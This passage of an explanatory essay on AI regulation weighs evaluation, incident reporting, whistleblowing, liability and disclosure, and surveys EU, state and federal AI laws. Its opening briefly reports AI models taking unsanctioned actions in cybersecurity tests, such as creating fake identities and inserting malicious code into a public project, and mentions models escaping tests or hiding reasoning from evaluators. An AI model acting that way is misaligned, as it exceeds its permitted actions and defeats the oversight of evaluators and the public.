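Some measures make AI companies easier to check without deciding who should own the technology. Outside evaluation is the most direct. Evaluators can test whether a model breaks out of its test environment, or send a hiring program pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's age. Axios reports that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cybersecurity tests, including attempts to create fake identities and slip malicious code into a public software project.

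Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September 2026 that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI supported him, but President Trump rejected the idea because it might make the United States lose its lead over China. Even evaluators with full access can miss a danger if a model hides its reasoning. They would also learn little about the bookkeeper's case by testing the underlying model, because the unfairness might come from how the vendor turned the model's answers into a score.

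Incident reporting can reveal patterns that no single company sees. If three developers each report one escape, a regulator can look for a common cause, and the same method would work for wrongful arrests in different cities. But a company can report only what it knows. New York will give developers 72 hours to report a critical incident after they determine, or have good reason to believe, that one has occurred, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). If that rule had covered the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI's 72 hours would have started only when the victim called. The public can also report suspected incidents to the state, which helps when other people notice an incident before the company does. The reports are confidential, though, so others may learn little from them. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports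 Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that New York at least share them with other states.

Employees often know about a problem before any report exists. An engineer might notice that managers had ignored a failed safety test, or that a screening program marked down applicants from poor neighborhoods. Legal protection makes the engineer less likely to lose a job for speaking up, but it doesn't remove every reason for silence. In 2024 TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* described a government-commissioned report that drew on conversations with more than 200 experts. Many of the AI company employees who shared concerns thought they would lose influence over later decisions if they went public. Whistleblowing also requires employees who can notice problems, and there will be fewer of them if AI does most of a company's research.

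Liability makes a company pay for harm it causes, and it works best for harm the company can afford. The bookkeeper could recover her lost wages if she could prove that the program was at fault, although she would probably need the vendor's records to do it. Liability is a weaker deterrent to catastrophe, because a company can lose no more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a 1% chance of causing $100 trillion in damage. The expected loss to the world is $1 trillion, but the company's own expected loss is only $10 billion, so it has far too little financial reason to be careful. If the catastrophe killed everyone, there would be no one left to sue. Mandatory insurance would help with medium-sized disasters, but no insurer could cover the largest.

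Disclosure supports the other measures, since evaluators, employees and courts can compare what a company does with what it has published. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) considers required transparency the right place to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. But disclosing a problem doesn't fix it. A company can publish an inadequate safety plan, and telling the bookkeeper that a program scored her application doesn't give her a way to appeal. Publishing too much about a company's security could also help thieves steal its models.

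### How the law divides the risks

Most of the new laws deal mainly with one risk or the other, and they are at very different stages.

| Law | Main subject | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Includes extra duties for models with "systemic risk" | Applies since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Hiring, education, credit, policing | Postponed to December 2, 2027 |
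| EU AI Act, high-risk products | Medical devices, machinery | Postponed to August 2, 2028 |
| California SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Catastrophic risk | Starts January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar, with independent audits | Starts at the beginning of 2027 |
| Colorado AI Act (2024) | Unfair automated decisions | Replaced by a weaker law in May 2026 |
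| FRONTIER Act (federal) | Audits and incident reports for the largest models | Bill under revision |

The EU AI Act places duties for "systemic risk", which it defines narrowly, on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. They must test those models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties cover some dangers besides loss of control. The Act's high-risk rules address harms in hiring more directly. They require vendors to manage risks, examine their data for bias, keep records and make human oversight possible, and employers to tell applicants about the system.

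A European bookkeeper will wait 16 months longer for those protections. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the July amendment that postponed them, attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. The law firm CMS notes that the rules for general-purpose models had already applied for almost a year by then. The amendment also gives the EU's central AI Office more power over systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, while national authorities remain responsible for most employers. It does address some present harm by banning AI systems made to create realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

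The American state laws on catastrophic risk resemble one another. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* explains that California requires large developers to publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's deadline is much shorter, and a company must alert the authorities within 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, large developers must also regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, and the current guidance sets quarterly deadlines. A company therefore can't avoid all scrutiny by never releasing a model. But the maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and Anthropic was spending about $3 million on computing and infrastructure every 40 minutes in the third quarter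 of 2026.

Consumer protection law covers much of what these laws leave out. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, including those that use AI. In a 2023 settlement, it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years because the chain's system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. State attorneys general have similar powers, which they used in their suits against OpenAI. The FTC and the states can punish a company for a harm that no AI law mentions, but they usually act after people have been hurt.

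New York is starting to combine the two approaches. On November 17 its attorney general created a unit that will enforce the RAISE Act and work on privacy, scams and online safety. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) reports that the office has invited complaints from AI industry employees. The same team could notice, for example, that a company with careless security was also careless with children's data.

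Federal proposals have sometimes traded one risk for the other. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill from June 2026, would have required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. In return, it would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Labor unions and consumer advocates objected. A safety group said the bill did too little about advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

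The FRONTIER Act, which the same two sponsors introduced in July, is narrower. It would stop states from adding requirements for AI developers on risk transparency, audits and incident reports, but states could still regulate the companies that use AI. One sponsor, Lori Trahan, has since proposed letting stricter state laws survive. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the other sponsor had not agreed, and that Trahan might proceed without him once Democrats control the House in January.

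Some division of labor between the federal government and the states makes sense. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, wants the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and the states to handle fraud, deepfakes and children's safety. An escaped AI system won't stop at a state border, while a state inspector can visit an employer. The arrangement would fail if the federal government took away the states' powers without using its own.

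### Evidence, tractability or lobbying?

The EU enforced its rules on systemic risk before its hiring rules, although Bommasani and colleagues consider the evidence on bias clearer than the evidence on loss of control. The strength of the evidence therefore doesn't explain the EU's timetable.

A better explanation is that the duties for systemic risk are easier to administer. They apply to a small number of developers under one central office, while the high-risk rules apply to a huge number of vendors, employers and public agencies across 27 countries, which need common standards and working regulators. American lawmakers also made their task easier by targeting a few companies. New York reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But a law can be easy to administer without making anyone much safer. An official can quickly confirm that a company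 has published a safety plan without knowing whether the plan would contain a superintelligence.

Lobbying has weakened laws on both sides, so it alone can't explain why one side got ahead. xAI and the US Justice Department sued over Colorado's law on automated decisions, and the state rewrote it before any court ruled. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes EPIC's complaint that the new version drops "many important safety and testing requirements". On July 1 the FTC asked for comments on a proposed policy that would treat laws like Colorado's as invalid where they conflict with federal regulation.

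Laws on catastrophic risk have met resistance too. Fiefia's bill in Utah would have required public safety plans and incident reports and let whistleblowers sue. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the White House called the bill "unfixable", and it died in the state senate. New York's RAISE Act became law, but the final version is narrower and less punitive than the one legislators first passed, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*.

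Industry groups also fail to block some AI laws. In May 2026, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law, but he signed it. The group says overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, which depends on the group's assumptions about how much faster companies would adopt AI.

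Companies may still influence which harms a law counts. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models* reports that Anthropic proposed a safety bill that would apply only when 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake. Such a threshold keeps a law focused on catastrophe, but it excludes Randal Quran Reid's week in jail and nearly every other harm that control asymmetry causes one person at a time. Lawmakers who adopt it need a second law to cover those cases, and Colorado's law of that kind lost its testing requirements.

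A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the European Commission wanted to link the start of the high-risk rules to the completion of standards and other support, but the final law sets fixed dates instead. Those dates will help show how much of the EU's delay was about readiness, because if the standards and authorities are ready by December 2027 and the EU postpones the rules again, it will have to be for another reason.
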